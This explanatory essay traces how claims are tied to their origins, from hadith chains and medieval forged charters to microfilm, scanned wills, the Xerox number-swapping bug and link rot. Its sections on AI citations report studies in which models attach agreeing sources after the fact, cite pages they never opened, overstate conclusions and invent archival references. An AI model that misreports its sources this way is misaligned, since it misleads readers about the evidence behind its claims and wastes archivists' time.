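The fall is consistent with the hypothesis but weak evidence for it. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring it different tasks. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone who asks only for help with code has not given up their views on history. And a sudden drop on the day of a release does not quite fit a slow cycle of learning and relearning. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, keep a random half of them on the older version, and ask everyone directly what they believe and how sure they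 are.

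## Provenance: tracing a claim to its origin

To tell whether two accounts are independent, a reader has to find out where each one came from. A record's *provenance* is the documented history of its origin and the people or processes it has passed through. Good provenance can show who made a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but showing that the record is true takes separate evidence.

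A record can be authentic and still be wrong, as a dispute over a church in Hampshire shows. In the twelfth century, Bishop Henry of Winchester gave the canons of Breamore Priory a charter for the church of Sopley. The charter was genuine, but a knight called Orricus had claimed to be the church's patron, and the bishop later accepted that this was false. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* quotes the letter in which Henry explained that he had acted "through ignorance of the relevant facts".

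A forged document can also be accurate. If a monk loses a charter in a fire and writes a replacement from memory, with the old date and the dead king's name, the replacement is a forgery, but its contents may all be true.

Archivists call a record *authentic* if it is what it claims to be, and *reliable* if it can stand for the facts it describes. In *Reliability and Authenticity*, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti warns against stressing either quality at the other's expense. In *Diplomatics*, named after the study of documents and their forms, she also distinguishes historical truth from juridical truth. Bishop Henry's charter had legal force until a church synod cancelled it, whatever Orricus's real position had been.

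### Chains of named transmitters

A *hadith* is a report of something that Muhammad said, did or silently approved. It normally comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on. Collectors also gave *isnads* for reports about early Muslims. For example, the story of how the caliph Uthman standardized the Qur'an passed through four people over roughly two centuries before it reached the ninth-century collector al-Bukhari. He got it from Musa, who got it from Ibrahim, who got it from Ibn Shihab al-Zuhri, who got it from Anas ibn Malik, a companion of the Prophet.

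Muslim scholars developed a way of grading these reports:

1. They check that the chain has no gaps. Each person must have been able to meet the next, so scholars compiled biographical dictionaries with dates, teachers and travels.
2. They check each person's honesty and memory. One early critic called knowledge of the transmitters half of all knowledge.
3. They compare the report with other versions. A report loses standing if it contradicts better-attested ones or has a hidden flaw, such as a name that someone substituted.
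4. They grade it as sound (*sahih*), good (*hasan*) or weak (*da'if*), or reject it as an invention.

The practice seems to have begun during a civil war. Ibn Sirin, a scholar from Basra who died in 728, reportedly said that nobody asked for an isnad until the war broke out. People then wanted to know whether a report came from their own side. Many historians now think he meant the war of 680–692, about half a century after Muhammad's death.

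Once listeners demanded chains, people had a reason to invent them. In 1950 the historian Joseph Schacht argued that many isnads had "grown backwards". In his account, a legal opinion that began with an eighth-century jurist later acquired a chain to one of the Prophet's companions, and later still to the Prophet himself. If Schacht was right, a chain with a missing link may be more trustworthy than a complete one, because forgers had no reason to leave gaps that critics would fault.

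Historians disagree about how much of a report's origin they can recover. When they draw all the chains of transmission for one report, the lines often meet at one person, called the *common link*. Schacht's followers tend to think this person put the report into circulation. Harald Motzki thought the common link was more likely the first person to collect and teach such reports systematically, so the report could be older.

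Motzki and Gregor Schoeler independently developed a test, now called *isnad-cum-matn* analysis (the *matn* is the text of the report). It compares the wording with the chains:

1. Collect every known version of a report.
2. Draw a diagram of the chains.
3. Group the versions by wording, without using the chains.
4. See whether the two groupings match. If versions that supposedly came through one teacher share phrases that other versions lack, the teacher probably did pass them on. Someone who copied a text and invented a chain for it would usually have wording close to his real source and not to the person he named.
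5. Use what the groups have in common to work out what the common link taught.

Görke, Motzki and Schoeler (2012), in *First-Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad?*, use this method to trace some stories to Urwa ibn al-Zubayr, a nephew of the Prophet's wife Aisha. The surviving narrative sources date from at least 150 to 200 years after Muhammad's death, so tracing stories to Urwa would close much of the gap. Stephen Shoemaker accepts that many of the stories go back to Urwa's student al-Zuhri, who died in 742, but thinks too few chains reach Urwa himself. Görke and colleagues reply that al-Zuhri and Urwa's son Hisham both passed on the story of a Muslim whom his own side accidentally killed at the battle of Uhud. Early Muslims would hardly have invented such an embarrassing story. Forgers would also have had good reason to attribute reports of other famous events to Urwa, because he was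 so respected, yet no report about Muhammad's birth is attributed to him.

These are good arguments that some of the stories came from Urwa. But he was born about a decade after Muhammad died, so even a perfect chain to him leads to someone repeating what others had told him.

### Keeping records in their original files

An isnad belongs to a single report, while archivists apply provenance to whole collections. According to the glossary of the Society of American Archivists (SAA), archivists should keep records from different sources separate and preserve the order in which the creators kept them.

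Nineteenth-century archivists developed this rule in stages. In the 1840s, French archivists began to keep each institution's records together, a principle called *respect des fonds*. According to the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), they still sorted the papers inside each collection by subject, then by date, place or alphabet. In 1881 the Prussian State Archives added the rule that records should stay in their original order.

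The order matters because many records make sense only when read with those filed around them. If an unsigned, undated note reading "Request refused" lies in a ministry's file between a widow's petition of 3 May and her appeal of 20 May, a historian can tell which request it refers to and roughly when it was written. An archivist who moved the note to a folder labelled "Refusals" would destroy that evidence, even though the note's text would be unchanged.

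AI retrieval does something similar on a small scale when it separates a passage from the document around it. The original file may be intact, but the model receives only the passage.

### Family trees of manuscripts

When an original text is lost, scholars can use the errors in surviving copies to work out which copies were made from which. They call the resulting family tree a *stemma*. The method is closely associated with Karl Lachmann, who broke with the received text of the New Testament in 1831.

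Suppose that a chronicle survives in four manuscripts, A, B, C and D.

1. The editor compares them and looks for errors that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately. Shared correct readings prove little, because any copy could have inherited them from the original.
2. C and D both skip the same line, which leaves half a sentence. D also repeats all of C's other errors, adds some of its own, and has a blank exactly where a stain hides a word in C. D is therefore a copy of C.
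3. The editor sets D aside. Whatever it contains came either from C or from D's own scribe.
4. A and B both put a duke's death before his birth, an error that C doesn't have. Each also has errors that the other lacks, so neither is a copy of the other. Both descend from a lost manuscript, which the editor calls *x*.
5. C lacks *x*'s errors and has its own, so C and *x* go back to the original separately.

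```
original (lost)
├── x (lost)
│   ├── A
│   └── B
└── C
    └── D
```

The editor can now use the tree, rather than a count of manuscripts, to choose between readings. If B has 14 ships and the other three have 40, then 40 is almost certainly the original number, because it appears in both branches. If A and B have 300 horsemen while C and D have 200, the tree doesn't settle the question, because each branch supports a different number. The editor then has to judge which number a scribe was more likely to get wrong. Ten more copies of C would make the count twelve to two in favor of 200 horsemen, but they wouldn't make that number any more likely. Henige used the same reasoning when he traced two respected histories of Elmina to one book.

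An editor can safely ignore a copy only while the manuscript it was made from survives in full. For example, two copies of *Beowulf* made in the 1780s contain letters that have since crumbled from the edges of the burnt manuscript.

The method works badly when a scribe compared two manuscripts and took readings from both, because the copy then has two parents. In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier noticed another problem, which was that nearly all published trees had exactly two branches. He suspected that editors liked two branches because they could then choose between the readings whenever the branches disagreed. Hadith scholars face related problems. Leube (2026), in *Conceptionalizing the Process of Transmission of Muslim Cultural Memories*, points out that isnad-cum-matn analysis in effect turns chains of transmitters into a stemma, and raises three fundamental challenges to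 doing so.

Even a flawless stemma leads only to the earliest text the copies share. If the chronicler miscounted the horsemen, the restored text will repeat the error.

### Forging proof for rights that may have been real

*From Memory to Written Record* (1979), by the historian Michael Clanchy, describes how people in England came to rely on documents between 1066 and 1307. Before the Norman Conquest, a monastery could often defend its claim to land with witnesses and long possession. Afterwards, it had to convince foreign rulers who knew nothing of its past. Royal courts also increasingly wanted specific documents, even where the old charters were vague or had never existed.

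Many monasteries forged documents they lacked. Clanchy placed the peak of this forgery in the century after the Norman Conquest and argued that the forgers "re-created the past in an acceptable literate form". In his view, they often believed in the rights they were documenting and were updating the proof of a claim more than inventing one. The historian Levi Roach finds the same practice in much of Europe from the tenth century, and the University of Exeter's *Forgery of official documents by monks was rife across medieval Europe* describes it as the "white lie of the Middle Ages".

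Clanchy's explanation fits old abbeys such as St Albans and Glastonbury, but it fits Breamore less well because the priory dated only from the 1130s and had no ancient rights to reconstruct. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* examines a Breamore charter in the name of Henry I, who died in 1135. The parchment has the right size and shape, with a slit for a seal. But the text confirms everything the canons might acquire in future, and Henry's scribes never wrote such a clause. The handwriting is also awkward, especially in the capital M of a witness's name, as if someone were imitating an unfamiliar style.

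Other people also claimed nearly all the properties in the forged charter. A landowner called Ingelram had apparently led both Breamore and Reading Abbey to hope for his church at Whitsbury. He then became a monk at Reading and gave the church to the abbey, which may have responded to the forgery by altering its own documents to strengthen its claim. In 1164, Henry II persuaded Reading to let Breamore have the church in return for five pounds of incense a year.

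By then, Henry II had issued a genuine charter whose wording closely follows the forged one. His scribes removed the clause about future gifts but kept much of the rest. Someone who checked only Henry's charter would find a genuine royal seal and no alterations, even though part of its content came from a forgery.

Demand for written proof therefore encouraged people to supply proof in the form the courts wanted, as demand for complete isnads had, and this didn't always make claims more reliable. But it also gave later scholars evidence to examine, since a forger had to produce a document with handwriting they could compare.

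### Citations that are not the source

When a language model learns a fact in training, its parameters don't record which pages contained it, so the fact has no recorded chain of sources. Most commercial developers don't publish their training text. When developers do publish it, researchers can search it for sentences that match an answer, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned the fact there, because hundreds of other pages may contain it too.

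When an AI system links to pages it has retrieved, those links may not show where its claims came from, because the model may draw an answer from its training and then cite a page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore distinguishes a *correct* citation, which supports the claim, from a *faithful* one, which also influenced it. Researchers call attaching an agreeing source afterwards *post-rationalization*.

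Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, devised a way to catch it. In the case of Halbwachs, it would work like this:

1. A model fetches pages about him and answers that he died in 1945.
2. The experimenters change 1945 to 1971 everywhere in those pages, including the titles.
3. They ask the same question again.
4. If the model now answers 1971, it relied on the pages. If it still answers 1945, it relied on its training. They discard answers that give both dates or neither.

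Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims came from training. Within one family of models, larger ones tended to rely on training more, and models also relied on it more when the altered dates were less plausible. One model kept the date it had learned 4.6% of the time when the experimenters moved the date in the source by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by more than a century. Keeping the learned date is sensible if the source is wrong, but the model should then say that it disagrees. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model gave the altered date, added the one it had learned, and objected that the source seemed mistaken.

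The four larger models put citations on 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training, about the same rate as for other claims. Standard citation-checking software did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

The rates may not hold for current commercial systems, which are far larger. The test also covers only cases where the pages and the training disagree. When they agree, as they usually would about Halbwachs, nobody can tell which one produced the answer.

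Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a similar rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven, on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared a model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The extra training didn't make the citations more faithful, and one agent did slightly worse.

A post-rationalized citation can still be useful. Historians also look up references for things they remember, and if the page contains good evidence, the reader can check it. But a model may cite the one page that agrees with its training and omit four that don't, so the reader sees support for the claim but no sign of the disagreement.

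### Measuring whether a citation supports a claim

Most tests check only whether the cited page supports an answer, not where the answer came from. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between citing a source that doesn't exist and citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. A test needs to check for both failures.

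Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked long research reports by 14 models in three steps. Software opened each link, then a language model judged whether the page was about the right subject and whether it supported the particular claim. For the 11 leading commercial models:

| Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The link works | 94–100% |
| The page is on the right subject | 81–96% |
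| The page supports the claim | 39–77% |

More searching made the citations less reliable. As the limit on searches and other steps rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the problem.

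These scores are probably too harsh. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even those it may not have been meant to cover. They also counted a claim as a failure if the judge was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an earlier benchmark that put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. All these models now have successors.

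For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 everyday conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also put 1,000 of the users' questions directly to the companies' models. Only 1–2% of links were invented. The citation next to a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, but many of the other claims had support elsewhere. On three of the platforms, 14–53% of claims matched a page that the system had found but not cited. At least 15–20% matched nothing it had found, and these claims were the least accurate.

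The uncited pages are a provenance failure that a fact-checker could easily miss. The claim may be true and a source may exist, but the reader has no way to reach it. Journalists in the EBU study found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, but they were judging only what the assistants showed them.

An AI system may cite pages it has not read, much as a historian might cite books from their catalogue entries. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs of two research agents. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 had opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2%. For the pages it did not open, Luna worked from search snippets, typically fewer than 600 characters long.

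Singha Roy and colleagues used an AI judge to score how far each conclusion went beyond the evidence. At first, 29% of Luna's conclusions and 61% of Sonnet's were materially overstated. With the full documents and an instruction to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. Either change alone helped much less. A human annotator agreed with 62% of the judge's warnings, so the improvement is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

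### Requests for records that never existed

Some references point to sources that don't exist. According to Library Learning Space (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose records of wars and prisoners are consulted worldwide, warned researchers about such references in December 2025. The ICRC's *Important notice* lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Chatbots had referred people to a *Journal of International Relief* and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository".

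Archival references are easy to imitate because they follow regular patterns, usually a few letters for the collection and numbers for the box and file. A model trained on thousands of real ones can produce another that looks right. The ICRC attributes the problem to chatbots always giving an answer, since they "cannot indicate that no information exists". This claim is too strong, because DeepSeek did so when Sand asked about Setsuko's diary. But many answers contain inventions, and the ICRC felt it had to assure people that it was not hiding documents it couldn't find.

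Checking AI-generated references takes up archivists' time. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimated ChatGPT had generated 15% of the reference questions it received by email. Some asked for invented books, which staff can look up in shared catalogues. Unique documents are harder to rule out, because a letter missing from the catalogue might still be in an unlisted box. The library planned to ask people to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and probably to limit the time its staff spend searching. A time limit could keep staff from finding a real document when a reader has copied its reference badly.

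Scholars could examine the parchment and handwriting of a forged charter, but a chatbot produces only a reference, so the only test is to search for the document. That search may turn up a real one. Waddington, who caught several false attributions, also credits AI systems with leading her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known existed.

### Signed files

Medieval kings attached seals to show that a charter was theirs. *Content credentials* do a similar job for digital files. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. For a photograph, it works as follows:

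1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the device.
2. It computes a *hash* of the image, a kind of checksum that is practically impossible to match with a different image.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the camera's maker.
4. It stores the signed package, called a *manifest*, in the file.
5. If someone crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds a second signed manifest that describes the edit and refers to the earlier one. An AI image generator can likewise sign a statement that it made the picture.
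6. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the image without recording it, the hashes won't match.

Many websites remove the manifest when people upload a file, and a screenshot doesn't carry one. Missing credentials therefore don't prove that a picture is fake, since most authentic pictures don't have any either. The standard lets publishers add an invisible watermark that can lead back to a stored manifest, but this helps only if they have added the watermark.

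The signature can also be valid when the picture is misleading. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake. In 2025 a photographer found a way to use the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III to make the camera sign an image it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates.

An archive could usefully sign its scans digitally, so that researchers would know that a picture of the Breamore charter came from the College of Arms in London and that nobody had retouched it. But the signature would be just as valid on a scan of a forgery. A chatbot's answer about the charter would also usually carry no credential once somebody copied it into an essay.

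### Recording how an AI system handled a record

Archives increasingly use AI to transcribe handwriting, describe photographs or find private information before opening a file to the public. A catalogue entry records what a document is, but not how a machine produced that description. Archivists in InterPARES Trust AI, an international research project, use the term *paradata* for information about the procedures and tools used on records, and who used them. The word comes from survey research, where it includes details such as how often an interviewer called before anyone answered.

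For a set of letters that a model transcribed, the paradata might include:

- which system made the transcripts, when, and with what instructions;
- what is known about the text it was trained on;
- how many errors it made on a sample that people transcribed by hand;
- which pages a person checked, and what they changed;
- why the archive chose this system and who approved it.

Tracing a claim becomes a larger task as research tools become more complicated. *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) describes Claude Science, a research program that combines language models with links to scientific databases, written sets of instructions called skills, and AI assistants with different roles. One assistant, the Reviewer, looks for errors such as invented citations. Cohen suggests that some parts of this system are hard to grasp. A library that keeps only the finished article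 loses most of what produced it.

Paradata, such as saved prompts and version numbers, can help a later reader decide what to distrust. For example, a reader who knows that GPT-4o transcribed an eighteenth-century Russian book would know to check any archaic letters against the printed page. But paradata can't explain why a model chose one word over another, and saved prompts and version numbers don't help anyone repeat the work once the model is gone.

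## What happens to originals after they are copied

A reader who distrusts a machine's transcript can check it against the original page, if somebody has kept the page. Archivists call a copy that people use in place of an original a *surrogate*. Microfilms and scans are the most common kinds. Surrogates reach people who could never visit the archive, but they also make the originals seem expensive to keep. Once a library has a newspaper on film, whoever pays for the shelves will ask why it needs the paper as well.

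One reason to keep the original is that the film may have missed something, such as colour, small print or a faint pencil note. Another is that some evidence is in the physical object rather than its words. In *The Social Life of Information* (2000), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid describe a medical historian in a Portuguese archive who sniffed old letters for vinegar, which people had once sprinkled on mail from towns with cholera. A scan would not have preserved this evidence of the disease.

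Checking a copy also requires the original. Suppose one page in 500 of a scanned collection has a serious mistake. Someone who compares 100 pages with the originals has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.998¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance of catching at least one bad page would require comparing about 1,500. Few archives have the staff for that, so many mistakes go unnoticed until a reader needs the page years later. An archive that still has the original can then scan it again.

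### Newspapers on microfilm

In *Double Fold* (2001), the novelist Nicholson Baker accused American libraries of destroying newspapers they were supposed to preserve. For decades, libraries had microfilmed bound volumes, often cutting off the bindings so the pages would lie flat, and then sold or thrown away the paper. Librarians believed they had little choice. Since the late nineteenth century, newspapers had used cheap wood-pulp paper, which turns acidic and yellow, and experts had predicted it would soon crumble.

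Baker thought that the experts were wrong about the paper and that libraries mostly wanted the shelf space. His title refers to a test of brittleness in which a librarian folds the corner of a page back and forth until it breaks off. Readers turn pages and don't fold their corners, so Baker tried turning a page of a book that had failed the test, and it survived hundreds of turns. The films had blurred and missing pages, and sometimes missing months. They were also black and white, which was a particular loss for papers like Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World*, whose Sunday editions were full of colour illustrations.

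When the British Library disposed of its American newspapers in 1999, Baker used some of his savings to help buy thousands of volumes, including a long run of the *World*. He stored them in an old mill in New Hampshire, and in 2004 they went to Duke University.

Richard Cox, who taught archival studies at the University of Pittsburgh, replied in *Vandals in the Stacks?* (2002) that no institution can keep everything and that choosing what to keep is a large part of an archivist's job. Besides a warehouse, an institution must pay for cataloguing, climate control and staff to fetch volumes for readers. Money spent on one set of old newspapers can't be spent on other records that may be in worse condition and have no copy. Cox thought Baker had treated a hard problem of priorities as a simple case of vandalism.

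Cox's argument is strong for any single library, since hundreds of libraries had no need to keep the same volumes of the same newspaper. The argument is weaker for the country as a whole, which could have afforded a few complete sets, and Baker was asking for little more than that.

Each library could assume that another would keep the paper original. If 50 libraries own a newspaper and each independently has a 90% chance of discarding it, the chance that all 50 do so is only about 0.5%. But the libraries' decisions were linked, because they followed the same advice about acidic paper and often bought prints of the same film. A page missing from the film in Ohio was therefore missing in Oregon too. Discarding the paper seemed safer as more libraries owned the film, even though the extra prints didn't supply the missing pages.

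### A plan to destroy old wills

Libraries could hope that another copy of a newspaper existed somewhere, but an original will is usually the only one. The courts of England and Wales have kept every will that has gone through probate since 1858, and storing them costs about £4.5 million a year. In December 2023, the Ministry of Justice's *Storage and retention of original will documents* proposed scanning them, keeping the scans forever and destroying most of the paper originals after a suggested 25 years. It would have kept the paper wills of famous people.

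The ministry argued that a good scan would show signatures, corrections and notes in the margin as clearly as the paper. It had been scanning new wills since 2021 and reported that users were entirely satisfied.

Almost 1,600 people and organizations replied, and most strongly opposed the plan. The ministry's response, also called *Storage and retention of original will documents* (2025), sets out their reasons. Some had received scans with blurred or missing parts and got a proper copy when they asked again, which would have been impossible if the original had been destroyed. Lawyers pointed out that experts can test ink and paper for forgery but can't run those tests on a scan. There is no time limit on a challenge based on fraud, and some have come more than 25 years later. Others objected to the exception for famous people because fame can come late. They cited Alan Turing and the nurse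 Mary Seacole, whose achievements the public fully recognized only long after their deaths.

Several people raised weaker objections, such as that cyber-attacks or obsolete software would destroy the scans. Fire and floods can destroy paper too, and a scan is a useful backup if that happens. Many of the lawyers thought a good digital copy would be enough once the period for likely challenges had passed.

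In January 2025, the government dropped the plan, which leading historians had called "sheer vandalism", according to the Law Gazette. The collection of wills and supporting papers then contained about 110 million documents, so keeping it costs about four pence per document a year.

That decision saved the paper originals but left the ministry with the cost of keeping them. The ministry warned that it might not be able to afford to scan the older wills systematically, so it still scans one only when somebody asks for it. According to the Law Society's *Probate changes*, the fee for a copy rose from £1.50 to £16 in November 2025. Twenty wills now cost a family historian £320 instead of £30, so fewer people may read them.

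### The copier that changed the numbers

In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that copies and scans, had changed numbers in a building plan he scanned. In the scan, one room had an area of about 22 square metres and a much larger room had only 14. The fault left none of the blurs, stains or missing edges that people usually look for when they compare a scan with its original.

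Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, explains how this happened. The machine was not trying to read the text, because he had switched off character recognition. It was trying to make the file smaller:

1. The software cut the image of the page into small patches, often single characters.
2. It grouped patches that looked alike.
3. It saved one patch from each group and recorded everywhere on the page that the group's members belonged.
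4. When somebody opened the file, the computer pasted the saved patch into all those places.

If the software in Xerox's machines grouped a small 6 with an 8, it replaced the 6 with a sharp 8. In a table of costs, 65 became 85. One model made the same mistakes every time Kriesel scanned the plan, while another made different ones on each run. A safe version of this method also saves the differences between each patch and the one that replaces it, but Xerox's machines left out that step.

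The Register's *Xerox admits there's no fix yet for number-fudging copiers* (2013) reports that Xerox first blamed users for lowering the quality settings. Kriesel then produced wrong numbers at a setting that Xerox had recommended, and the company confirmed that its software had contained a bug for eight years. The bug affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox released a fix within weeks, but it had no central list of customers, so nobody knows how many machines received the fix. In 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned the file format, JBIG2, for archival use. Kriesel points out that the format was not at fault, since it can also store a page without loss.

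The repair did not correct documents already scanned. An expert can find where the machine reused an image patch in these files, but can't recover what was there before. An office that shredded its paper after scanning therefore can't trust the numbers in its scans or correct them.

A language model's errors are similar in that both systems fill a place with a familiar pattern, and a wrong result looks as good as a correct one. Readers have learned to be careful with a smudged number, but these errors have no such visible sign.

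Despite this resemblance, the copier differs from a language model in three ways. The copier could only reuse patches from the same document, so it might swap one digit for another but could not add a room to the plan. A language model can add a sentence, a date or a whole diary, as Gemini did for Setsuko. The copier also compared shapes without regard to meaning, so its errors could look absurd in context, which is how Kriesel caught them. A language model's errors tend to make sense in context, so readers are less likely to notice them. Finally, Xerox could remove the fault and still have a working copier, but a language model's plausible errors come from the same procedure as its correct answers. Developers can make those errors rarer but can't simply remove the cause.

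The closest AI equivalent is a model that transcribes old pages, such as the one that added archaic letters to its transcripts of Russian books. A library that replaced its books with such transcripts would have no originals to check them against, like the office that shredded its papers.

### Books cut up for scanning

AI companies have also destroyed originals to copy them. In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for using their books without permission. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company built part of its library by spending many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and discarded the paper. Each book became a file with page images and searchable text.

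Alsup held that this scanning was *fair use*, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Anthropic had bought the books, the files saved space and made them searchable, and there was no evidence that it had passed the files to anybody outside the company. It also helped that the company had not ended up with two copies: "One replaced the other." (Alsup separately found that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.)

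On this reasoning, discarding the paper books helped Anthropic's legal case. If the company had scanned them and then given them to a public library, one purchase would have produced two usable copies, and its case might have been weaker. Copyright law here gave a company a reason not to keep the books, although it wasn't designed to decide which books survive.

Whether anything of value was lost depends on which books were destroyed. Destroying one copy of a novel that sold 200,000 does no harm to the work. As with the medieval romances, the risk is greater for obscure titles, such as a local history that a small press printed in a run of 300, many of which have since been thrown away. The ruling doesn't list the titles, so outsiders can't tell how many such books were destroyed. A library's readers could at least use a microfilm, but Anthropic's scans are private, so they don't replace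 the paper for anyone else.

Copies of one book can also differ, as those of Shakespeare's First Folio do. The scholar Charlton Hinman worked out how printers had produced it by comparing dozens of copies line by line at the Folger Library in Washington. He could not have done this if the library had kept only a scan of one copy. Readers add differences too. Book Traces, a University of Virginia project, searched the university's library books from before 1923 for notes, inscriptions and things readers had left inside, and found them in about 12% of the books.

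For most modern paperbacks these losses are trivial, and so many copies remain that destroying a few million books makes little difference. It would be dangerous if many buyers did this at once, each assuming, as the libraries did with newspapers, that others were keeping the paper copies. A company could avoid most of this danger if it checked a shared library catalogue before cutting up a book and set aside any title with only a few recorded copies.

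### A second Domesday Book

Digital originals can become unreadable even when they are undamaged. In 1986, 900 years after William the Conqueror's officials surveyed England for the Domesday Book, the BBC published a new survey on two LaserDiscs, optical discs the size of a vinyl record. About a million people took part, many of them schoolchildren who described and photographed the places where they lived. Reading the discs required a particular Acorn computer and a special player. Together these cost around £5,000, and few schools bought them.

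By the early 2000s, working players were rare, and newspapers were contrasting the project with the original Domesday Book, which people could still read after nine centuries. The discs mostly still worked, but the equipment and the knowledge of how to use it had nearly disappeared.

Researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan rescued the material in 2002 by *emulation*. They copied the data off the discs while they still had a player, then wrote a program that imitated the player and the Acorn computer so that the original software could run on a modern machine. Others went back to the BBC's master videotapes, which had better pictures than the discs. In 2011, the BBC put much of the schoolchildren's material on a website. It closed the site in 2018, and readers now depend on a copy at the National Archives.

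The BBC Domesday Project suggests that digital records last only if people look after them, though it is often cited as proof that they don't last. The rescuers had the discs, the tapes, a working player and help from some of the people who had built the system. They would have had much more trouble if the BBC had thrown out the tapes in 1986 because the discs were finished.

### How much of the web has gone

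Web pages disappear faster than the Domesday discs did. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues took about a million pages that the public archive Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023, and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter no longer worked, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and, after only two years, 22% of those from 2021. In most cases the website itself still existed.

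This count is conservative because it includes only pages that returned one of nine error codes or no valid response. A page still counts as surviving if its owner has replaced every word on it, though it may be as useless as a missing page to someone trying to check a quotation.

A page that has gone from the live web may still exist in an archive. The largest web archive is the Wayback Machine, which the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, has run for decades. Software called a *crawler* visits web pages and saves dated copies, and anybody can look up an address and see what it contained on a given day. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked which of the pages from the 2024 study it had saved, using the full set of 5.4 million addresses:

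| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the live web | 56% | 18% |
| Gone from the live web | 16% | 10% |

About a quarter of the pages had disappeared, but only a tenth of the total had disappeared without a copy in the Wayback Machine. Losses were higher among older pages. The Archive had saved 38% of the missing pages from 2013, which leaves nearly a quarter of that year's pages with no copy there.

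The result slightly overstates how much the Archive saves. The Archive has absorbed much of Common Crawl's recent collection, the source of the sample, so it was almost certain to have the missing pages from the last three years. The check also didn't cover what the saved copies contained. On the other hand, some of the lost pages may survive in smaller archives.

Other studies give very different figures. Researchers at Old Dominion University, with the Internet Archive's help, tested 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021 and found about 65% of them dead in 2023. The pages in their sample were older on average, which explains some of the gap. The sample also came from the Wayback Machine, so every dead page in it had a copy, and the study can't show how much has been lost for good.

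The 18% in the top right of the table are pages that are still online but that nobody has saved in the Wayback Machine. If their owners delete them, they will join the 10% that are neither online nor saved there.

### Publishers shut out the Internet Archive

AI is now making that group larger without altering any records. Since 2025, many news publishers have blocked the Internet Archive from saving their pages, or limited what it can do with them, because they fear AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of paying for them.

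The best count comes from *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026), in Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. Deck and Tameez searched news sites' robots.txt files, which list the crawlers a site doesn't want, for crawlers they linked to the Archive. In January 2026, 241 sites listed at least one. By May, 382 did, including 342 local outlets. Most of the sites are in the United States, and many belong to five large chains, including USA Today Co. and McClatchy.

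The rise is probably smaller than it looks, because Deck and Tameez checked more sites in May and added crawler names to their list. They also counted one name that the Archive says it doesn't use, so a site that lists only that one may not be blocking anything. The same problem affects a widely repeated figure of 23 major news organizations, which appears in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). That figure counts sites that list a crawler called ia_archiverbot, which the Archive says it doesn't use either. Even so, these publishers evidently meant to keep the Archive out.

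Publishers restrict the Internet Archive to different degrees. The *New York Times* has imposed what The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* calls a "hard block" since late 2025. According to WIRED, the *Guardian* still lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and the Archive's API, which lets other software request data in bulk. The difference matters to later historians because the Archive can still hold copies of *Guardian* articles that somebody could one day open to readers, while a hard block prevents its crawler from making copies at all.

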